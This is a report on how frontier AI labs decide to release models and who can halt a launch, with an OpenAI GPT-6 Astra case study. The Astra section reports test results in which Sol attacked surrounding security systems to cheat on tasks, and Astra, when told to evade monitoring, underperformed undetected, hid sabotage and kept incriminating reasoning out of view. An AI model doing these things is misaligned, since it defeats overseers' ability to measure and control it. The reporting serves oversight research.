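# How frontier AI labs decide to release a model, and who can stop a launch

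## What a release decision involves

A release decision, or go/no-go decision, is a company's choice of whether, when and in what form to release a new AI model. The choice matters most at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Millions of people may start using such a model within days, and the developer usually knows more than anyone else about what it can do. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, staff review test results, someone decides whether to release the model, and a few people or bodies may be able to delay or undo the launch.

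Companies describe part of this process in safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted its first framework that September. The current version is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP. Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included all six companies above, each of which had written down conditions for halting a deployment. All but xAI had also set conditions for halting development.

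Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as refusals, usage monitoring and access limits. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI has two levels for each. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and as "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

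Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The first Critical case came in 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, concluded that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding made stronger safeguards compulsory, but somebody still has to judge how strong they must be, because the framework says only that risks must be "sufficiently" minimized.

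### From the end of training to general release

When a training run ends, only a small group of researchers can use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts containment first at this stage, with researchers keeping the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can reach. They also run evaluations, tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Some of these start earlier, on partly trained versions. A capability evaluation should draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

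At this point, the company decides whether the rest of its staff may use the model. The paperwork can consist of little more than results, notes on how the testers got them, and perhaps a memo that compares them with the thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI still describes that standard as an aspiration, but it now requires a review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before release.

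Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff, before or without public release. It carries risk even though no outsider has access, because staff use a frontier model for real work and give it access to code and confidential files. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter soonest inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. So the company has to decide which teams get the model, what it can access and who monitors it.

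The public may not hear about any of this. Anthropic has promised an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose sabotage or automated-research risks well beyond those it has already analyzed publicly. For other internal models, the RSP sets no deadline for a public document before release.

The next stage is limited release, in which only selected users get access, such as business customers, security researchers or a government body. The company decides who qualifies, what the contract allows and which safeguards apply, and it may loosen the safeguards for some users. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, separate AI filters that block dangerous requests, but exempts certain trusted users from them. By this stage the company usually has a draft of the system card, the access agreements and reports from early users. Some launches skip limited release, and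 some models are never released more widely.

General release makes the model available to anyone who accepts the terms of use. The company sets the date, decides on the final safeguards, and publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) that reports its tests and safeguards. Someone also has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place and is never zero because no filter catches everything.

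Anthropic has committed to assess this leftover risk for each type of threat and to explain whether the benefits justify it. It does so in Risk Reports, which cover all its public models together and appear every three to six months. A new model gets its own risk analysis at launch only if it is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analyzed. For other launches, readers may have to wait until the next report for the company's overall reasoning.

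### Several reviews for one launch

The review for severe risks is one of several that a launch usually has to pass. A product policy team checks how the model behaves in ordinary use, such as how it responds to someone in distress or to a request for election propaganda. Lawyers check copyright, contracts and the laws of each country where the product will be sold. Privacy staff check what the product records about people and how long it keeps the data. Security engineers look for ways to break into the product. A model far below every capability threshold can still fail any of these reviews. For example, it might fail the product policy review because it encourages users' delusions.

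At the six companies, the safety framework governs only the review for severe risks. Anthropic writes that the RSP covers catastrophic risks, while its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. It also says it will meet legal requirements beyond the RSP through separate documents. OpenAI makes a similar division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, addresses legal duties such as those under the European Union's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own account of how it handles the most serious risks. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently.

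Security falls on both sides of this border. All six companies' frameworks include measures against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but the security review covers ordinary bugs in a chat app. Some smaller developers divide the risks differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists discriminatory outputs among the risks in the frameworks of Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

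Who can stop a launch may differ from one review to the next. A company could let its lawyers block a product over a privacy problem but give its safety researchers only a right to object. Someone who read only the company's safety framework would not learn this.

### Four powers, and who must be told

Words such as "approve", "oversee" and "sign off" can refer to very different kinds of authority. An adviser makes a recommendation that the decider can ignore. Someone with the power to delay can stop a launch for a limited time against the decider's wishes, and someone with a veto can stop it indefinitely, but neither power includes ordering a launch. The decider makes the go/no-go decision and so accepts the residual risk. Someone with the power to reverse that decision can later withdraw or restrict the model.

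OpenAI's framework shows why the distinction is useful. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes recommendations on deployment, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions", but it is unclear from that phrase alone whether the committee can veto decisions, reverse them, or only hear about them afterward.

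Whether a company can reverse a release also depends on how it released the model. It can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and its board cannot recall those copies.

The fifth question is who must be told, and when. People can use their powers over a launch only if they know about it, though being told gives them no power by itself. Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the RSP) first approve a Risk Report, then promptly share it and their decisions with the board and with the trust that elects most of the board. A body that first hears after approval can still object, but not before the decision is made.

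In a hypothetical case, a company named Larkfield plans to release a model on a Tuesday. On the Friday before, the head of testing recommends waiting because the model came close to the company's threshold for cyberattack capability and two tests need another ten days. The head of product answers that a large customer has planned its own launch around Tuesday. The chief executive wants to go ahead.

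If the head of testing can only advise, Larkfield launches on Tuesday and her objection goes into the minutes. If she can delay the launch by up to two weeks, the customer has to wait and the tests finish, but after two weeks the chief executive can launch even if the results are bad. If she has a veto, she can block the release until the results satisfy her. If the decision is hers, the chief executive has to make the case to her on Friday.

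Suppose the evidence and opinions at Friday's meeting are the same and the chief executive still makes the decision, but a board committee can reverse it. Larkfield launches on Tuesday. The committee meets the following week, reads that two tests were unfinished, and orders the model withdrawn after eight days of public use. This works only if someone is required to tell the committee about the tests. If the rules require only a note that the launch took place, the directors have no particular reason to ask about testing, and the model stays available.

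### Who sits above the chief executive

When the chief executive decides, the remaining check is whoever can overrule or replace that person. Who has that power depends on who owns and controls the company, which varies a good deal across the six companies.

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and appoints its directors. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). OpenAI may also gain public shareholders. It filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not then decided on a date (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

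Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, went public in November 2026 with a more complicated arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, in practice, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders can fill the other three seats by themselves.

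The trustees choose their own successors. Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of Anthropic, but Zinner notes that their class of shares carries no vote on general matters. Outside investors therefore have little direct say over who runs the company, and the trust holds the formal power to change the board's majority.

The other four have more familiar structures:

- Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company in which the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes.
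- Microsoft is a listed company with no controlling shareholder, so its chief executive answers to a board that a wide spread of investors elects.
- Meta is a listed company whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is chief executive and chair and holds a majority of the votes.
- xAI is now part of SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs and controls.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared Anthropic's share classes to Zuckerberg's arrangement at Meta and Musk's at SpaceX. The comparison holds for the founders' 50.1% of the vote, but that voting power does not extend to the trust's four board seats. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board, so directors who overruled him on a launch would risk losing their seats.

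## Where evidence about release decisions comes from

Outsiders do not attend the meetings where executives decide whether to release a model, and companies rarely publish the minutes. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from material that people produced for other purposes, such as reassuring customers or winning a lawsuit. Some of it is good evidence of a company's rules but poor evidence of what its executives did in a particular case.

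The table below ranks the main kinds of source by how much they can establish about a particular launch, strongest first. The ranking is rough, since a careful newspaper investigation can establish more than a witness with a poor memory. It also depends on the question. A company's safety framework is near the bottom, but it is the place to start for learning the company's rules.

| Source | Who produces it, and why | What it can show | What it cannot show |
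|---|---|---|---|
| Court exhibits | Staff write emails, messages and notes as they work; lawyers later pick the ones that help their side | What people knew and wrote at the time | Conversations that nobody wrote down, and documents that neither side used |
| Sworn testimony | Witnesses, because a party to a lawsuit calls them | What a participant remembers seeing and hearing | Anything the lawyers did not ask about |
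| Company post-mortems | The company, usually after a public failure | Mistakes the company admits, and the order of events | Failures that nobody outside noticed |
| Legal disclosures | Company lawyers, because the law requires them | Ownership, formal powers and some incidents | How people use their powers in practice |
| Investigative reporting and books | Journalists, for their readers | Disputes inside the company, often from several people | The names and motives of anonymous sources |
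| Leaks | Current or former staff, often because they object to a decision | A document or event that the company kept private | Whether the case is typical |
| System cards | The company, to inform users and keep its commitments | Which tests the company reports, with results and safeguards | Who objected, and how close the decision was |
| Safety frameworks | The company, by choice or because the law requires it | Thresholds, required safeguards and formal roles | Whether anyone followed the rules |
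| Outside scorecards | Nonprofits and researchers, to compare companies and press them to improve | Gaps in published rules, and changes over time | Decisions that the company kept private |

### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a company's set of promises about future launches, and the company can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes a scorecard called the *AI Safety Index* (2026). It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a danger limit.

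Labs revise their safety frameworks, so a reader checking a launch against one needs the version in force that day. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was asking Anthropic to reverse changes that version 3.0 had made to its pause commitments. California law now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that breaks its own framework may also be breaking the law.

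A company normally publishes a system card with the model, so the people writing it already know that the company decided to launch. Cards are useful for checking which tests a company ran, but they mostly cover approved models, because a company usually has no reason to write one for a model that fails its review and stays unreleased.

Post-mortems can be more revealing, because a company that explains a failure may have to describe the decision that allowed it. OpenAI published one in 2025 after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Such an admission is more credible than a denial, since a company gains little by inventing its own mistakes. But companies tend to write post-mortems about failures that users have already noticed.

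A company that misleads investors in a stock market filing can face lawsuits, so Anthropic's filing is good evidence of who elects its directors. Such filings are unlikely to mention an argument between directors over a launch date.

### Sworn evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

The main source of sworn accounts is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing the defendants of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

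Besides Musk, Altman and Brockman, the witnesses included co-founder Ilya Sutskever and board chair Bret Taylor (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury also heard from former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (Fortune, 2026). The evidence included emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal (KTVU, *Live updates*). The court streamed audio of the trial to the public from May 4.

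Some of the testimony came from depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial and keep a transcript. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video under penalty of perjury, as Futurism noted. She claimed that Altman had wrongly told her a new model could skip a safety board's review. Unlike a reporter's source, who can stay anonymous and end the interview, Murati gave her account under her own name to lawyers who could press her on it.

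Cross-examination by the opposing lawyer can show how much a witness knows. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk what he knew about the company's safety protocols, and Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he was then asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" His reply suggests that he was not relying on close knowledge of OpenAI's published tests, though that does not make his criticism wrong.

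Lawyers can also compare what a witness says in court with earlier records. When an OpenAI lawyer questioned Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk, he or she repeatedly read from her deposition where it seemed to differ from her answers. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Zilis conceded she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Zilis generally accepted what documents from the time showed, although she offered to "put them in context". Exhibits rank above testimony in the table because a witness who remembers events differently from her own emails usually has to accept what the emails show.

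The trial record still has gaps on launches. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety after its 2023 deal with Microsoft, and they used launches mainly as examples. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. Many witnesses also had something at stake. Musk controls xAI, which competes with OpenAI; Murati runs another AI company; and Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion.

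Much of the questioning was about character. Under cross-examination, Altman said there had surely been times in his life when he did not tell the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost anyone would have to answer that way, and the answer does not help establish what he told a colleague about a particular model. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had found no document that settled the case. The judge said the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed.

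The jurors did not have to choose, because on May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

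The jury therefore made no finding on the disputed launches, and its verdict neither confirms nor refutes the witnesses' accounts. Even a verdict on the merits might not have resolved the disputes, because a jury could have decided Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without ruling on whether any particular model had skipped a review. Musk said he would appeal.

### Why bypassed reviews surface and quiet delays do not

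Lawsuits, leaks and investigations tend to expose cases in which something went wrong. When a launch skips a review, an employee may be angry enough to call a reporter, and the story concerns a product that people already use. If a committee holds a model back for two weeks, outsiders don't notice because they never knew the original date, and the people who wanted the delay have nothing to complain about. A company may announce a delay to look careful, but then the public hears only about the delays that suit the company.

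A lack of publicly known blocks may be weak evidence about how strict a company's review is. In an invented example, two companies each propose 20 launches. One has a strict committee that blocks 1 launch in 10, and 1 in 4 of those blocks becomes public. The other has a committee that approves every launch. Outsiders may see no blocks at either company.

Each launch at the strict company has a 1/10 × 1/4 = 2.5% chance of a block that the public hears about, and so a 97.5% chance of no such block. If the launches are independent, the chance that the public hears of no block in all 20 is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, compared with 100% at the company with the rubber stamp.

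Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have a strict committee or a rubber stamp, then sees 20 launches without a public block. The probability of a rubber stamp should rise from 50% to about 62% (1 divided by 1.6), a small change for what might be years of watching. The chance of seeing no public block from a strict committee would fall below 5% only after 119 launches. But a single public block would rule out a committee that never blocks.

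The same bias distorts comparisons between blocks and bypasses. Suppose that 2 of the strict company's 20 launches also bypass the committee, and that 3 in 4 bypasses become public. On average, the committee blocks two launches and two bypass it, but the public hears of 1.5 bypasses and 0.5 blocks. The committee therefore seems to fail three times as often as it works. A count of known incidents is a poor guide to how often a company follows its own rules.

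### What scorecards add

Scorecards rely mostly on the same public record, so they have many of the same gaps. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not Microsoft. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using public material from up to June 3 and answers to a survey the institute sent the companies. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

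Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C means the whole panel thought a company was mediocre or half thought it good and half thought it poor. One panel member, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also testified for Musk at the trial as an expert witness, at $5,000 an hour. Agreement between the index and his testimony should therefore not count as two independent opinions.

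The institute's recommendations are more useful than its grades for studying launches. It wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives, but Google DeepMind would get the same comment if it had such a body and had never described it publicly.

The institute also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Seven months earlier, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. Grading even a published document takes judgment, and one group may have accepted wording that the other considered too weak to count. The two groups may also have read different versions of the framework.

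### What an internal auditor could check

Internal auditors examine a company's own controls and report to its board. They are standard at banks and listed companies, and professional rules call for giving them unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of outside testing of models and some security certification, but little evidence that anyone was independently checking whether AI companies complied with their safety frameworks.

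With full access, an auditor could do several things that outsiders cannot:

- Find documented cases in which the framework halted or changed a launch.
- Read unredacted board and committee minutes, looking for launches that went ahead despite dissent or unresolved safety concerns.
- Compare launches with the company's internal limits on acceptable risk.
- Confirm that the model the company released is the same version that its testers evaluated.
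- Read the raw logs of attempts to break the safeguards, and check whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked particular prompts.

The search for halted launches would remove much of the selection problem, because the auditor could count blocks that never became public. In the invented example, an auditor at the strict company would expect to find two blocks in 20 launches. The chance of finding none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while a newspaper reader has a 60% chance of hearing of none. This assumes that the company keeps honest records of its blocks, and there may be no record when someone informally persuades a product team to wait.

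Written policies can also make a company's practices look better than they are. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. They propose that auditors interview employees and examine incident records as well as read policies. An auditor who reads only the policies can judge whether a rule is well designed, but not whether it works.

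An auditor would often arrive after the launch. Annual audits are the usual baseline. Gomez and colleagues suggest a rapid review for cases such as a release without the required safety sign-offs, but even that takes six to eight weeks, and by then the model may have millions of users. The auditor could tell the board what happened, but someone else would decide whether to restrict or withdraw the model.

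Outsiders may also doubt employees who audit their own employer. Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists while limiting what they see. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk is a partial precedent. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets but leaves the reviewer dependent on the company's answers.

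Internal audit reports go to management and the board. Directors could learn how many launches their safety staff had blocked, but the public would find out only if the company published the number or someone leaked it.

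## OpenAI: a safety group advises and the chief executive decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a frontier model or names someone else to decide. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) first reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. These roles come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI issued in April 2025 and apparently had not replaced by early December 2026.

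### From test results to a recommendation

The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to powerful agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), even if only staff will use them, and to big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the SAG decides.

Testing begins with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that staff run on every such model. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical level. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, staff test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, since users may find better techniques after the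 launch.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, along with anything that affects how to read them. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or, if it needs more evidence, ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. The SAG judges all the evidence together, including the quality of the tests, and is not bound by the scores. It can therefore discount a badly designed test, but a model can also exceed a warning score and still count as below the threshold.

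When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. They match each of these ways to safeguards, describe how well the safeguards work, and estimate the risk that remains. OpenAI also sets a minimum result that each safeguard should reach.

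With both reports in hand, the SAG has three options:

- It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommend deployment.
- It can ask for more testing of the safeguards.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release.

OpenAI also tells the SAG to aim for requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A member who wanted to delay a model by a month would have to explain why a smaller step, such as limiting who gets access, was not enough.

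### What Appendix B gives the chief executive

The framework's Appendix B, which sets out who decides, defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and members, and can reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation may reflect the chair's view even if other members disagree.

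OpenAI says it uses short terms to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some continuity. Short terms also make it easy for leadership to drop an adviser who keeps recommending against launches, because it can let the term run out instead of removing them.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG. Under Appendix B, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by withholding or delaying its advice. The rule is defensible, since a committee that could stall indefinitely would in effect have a veto. But it is not limited to emergencies, for which OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure. The SAG is like the head of testing in the Larkfield example who can only advise.

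The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to accept the residual risk and launch the model, and the board may reverse that decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process as a launch. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but leadership makes the final decision, so the person whose decisions the framework governs can also approve changes to it.

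OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, so there would be a record if leadership overruled the group. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its evaluations and its reasons for deploying, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. Outsiders might therefore learn of an override only from an employee who had asked for the summary.

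### Weaker safeguards when a rival has few

Suppose a competitor releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons, with hardly any safeguards. Anyone looking for that help can now get it from the competitor, and strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect the public less than before. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in such a case. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

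- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause has some logic, because the danger to the public depends on every model an attacker can use. The weak condition is the first, because OpenAI makes that assessment itself, probably just after a competitor's launch, when the commercial pressure to follow is strongest. The assessment can also go out of date if the rival later repairs its safeguards, which may leave OpenAI's model the easier one to misuse.

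The third condition stops OpenAI from becoming the less careful of the two companies, but it would allow OpenAI to go from being much more careful than the other company to only slightly more careful.

A rival's launch can also affect an ordinary review, because the SAG considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires a public acknowledgment only when OpenAI adjusts its required level of safeguards, so a competitor's release could influence a particular decision without any announcement.

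### The Frontier Governance Framework

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's May 2026 document on its legal duties, refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on deployments.

Its main addition to the release decision is OpenAI's commitment to document why a model's risks are acceptable, using recommendations from the SAG and, where available and appropriate, outside experts. This written justification has to include foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid. For instance, OpenAI might accept a risk because a filter blocks nearly all attempts at misuse, and note that this reasoning would fail if someone published a reliable way around the filter.

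This could make the decision to accept risk easier to check later, because an auditor could compare the stated conditions with what happened after the launch. But OpenAI commits to publishing only details of its risk assessments, not the justification, and it gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk.

The document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. For users in the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. OpenAI must publish any material change to the document, along with its reasons, within 30 days of making it.

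The top tier for cyberattacks, Tier 3, uses almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development after a Critical finding until it has specified suitable safeguards, but the newer document does not require a halt at Tier 3. It bars deployment only while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

The difference may have legal consequences. OpenAI says the Frontier Governance Framework is the one California law requires it to have. If the company ignored the halt rule in its older framework, it would break a public promise, but it is less clear that it would break that law.

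### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave the first public notice about Astra, its first Critical model, on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. It confirmed the designation on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first notice.

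The evidence for the designation came from both automated and expert tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the benchmark might be contaminated, for example because Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On the new version, Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

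In the expert-led tests, Astra also found a way for a web page file to run commands on the computer that opened it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published examples cover a browser, its engine and one operating system. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole to be enough. If the SAG used its broad discretion over thresholds here, doing so favored caution.

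OpenAI then had to show that it could manage both the risk of a malicious user directing Astra to attack someone and the risk of Astra taking unauthorized actions without being told to.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, ran classifiers, and searched for abuse afterward. It restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a program called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get forbidden help from a model, compared with 59% for Sol.

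Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5% of those requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. This shows how much depends on the other layers, but it is not an estimate of successful attacks, because real attempts are not independent and the classifiers may catch requests the model doesn't refuse.

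The framework calls for a minimum result for each safeguard, but OpenAI's September 1 post does not give one for refusals. Readers can see that Astra's 91.5% improved on Sol's result, but not whether a lower score, such as 85%, would also have been enough.

To guard against unauthorized actions, OpenAI relied on training and on monitors that track the model's reasoning and behavior. In one test, staff gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

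On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported less reassuring findings. Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

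These results matter for the release decision because the monitors are one of the safeguards, and whoever approved the launch accepted that the monitors could miss things. Hidden underperformance is also a problem for the Capabilities Report, though less so in cybersecurity, where Astra is already at the top level, than in biology or AI self-improvement, where a model could score below a threshold it had actually crossed.

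### Whether OpenAI had to halt

Version 2 required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It did not include that standard, and the examples of safeguards in its last appendix were for High models only. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

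OpenAI does not appear to have published such an update before Astra reached it. Instead, it specified the safeguards in a series of posts. On August 7 it announced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

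OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, gave more detail. Programs that run code written by a model now needed stronger isolation, and a single security failure was not supposed to let a model reach the internet. If monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

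OpenAI publicly specified the release safeguards on September 1. By then it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. The pause in that run was one of several that summer.

OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra but continued some of it under stricter controls. Whether this complied with version 2 depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal designation on September 1, OpenAI did not need to stop, because it had already specified its development safeguards. If it began on August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the company should have stopped all development of Astra until the new controls were specific enough.

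The earlier date fits OpenAI's practice better. The Frontier Governance Framework says the company had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. On that reading, the August events were a partial halt. OpenAI could answer that it published the first controls on the same day as the warning, and that version 2 required it only to specify safeguards and set no level of detail for them.

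That answer shows a gap in the rule, which is that OpenAI could end the halt by writing a new standard. It wrote at least the public version when it already had a model that needed to meet it. A standard set in 2025 would have been harder to tailor to Astra, but it might also have been worse, because OpenAI learned a good deal about containment in the summer of 2026.

### Who approved the release

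In its posts of August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3, OpenAI did not say who approved Astra's launch. On September 1 it wrote "we believe" that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, which is the test the SAG must apply. Under Appendix B, the SAG should have assessed the safeguards and sent its recommendation to leadership. Sam Altman or a delegate should then have accepted the residual risk and approved the launch.

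The four posts do not establish whether it happened that way. They don't report whether the SAG asked for changes, whether its members disagreed, whether leadership followed its advice, or who approved the new controls in August. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it was still running a new wave of tests against them. At launch two days later, it wrote that it had performed new rounds of this testing.

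OpenAI kept changing the system card after the launch. On September 22, it added Astra's results on some alignment evaluations that it had updated, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, it added an appendix on Dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. Under version 2, a significant new feature needs another review if it means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The change log does not show whether the SAG conducted one for Dots.

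### The dispute over the preparedness team

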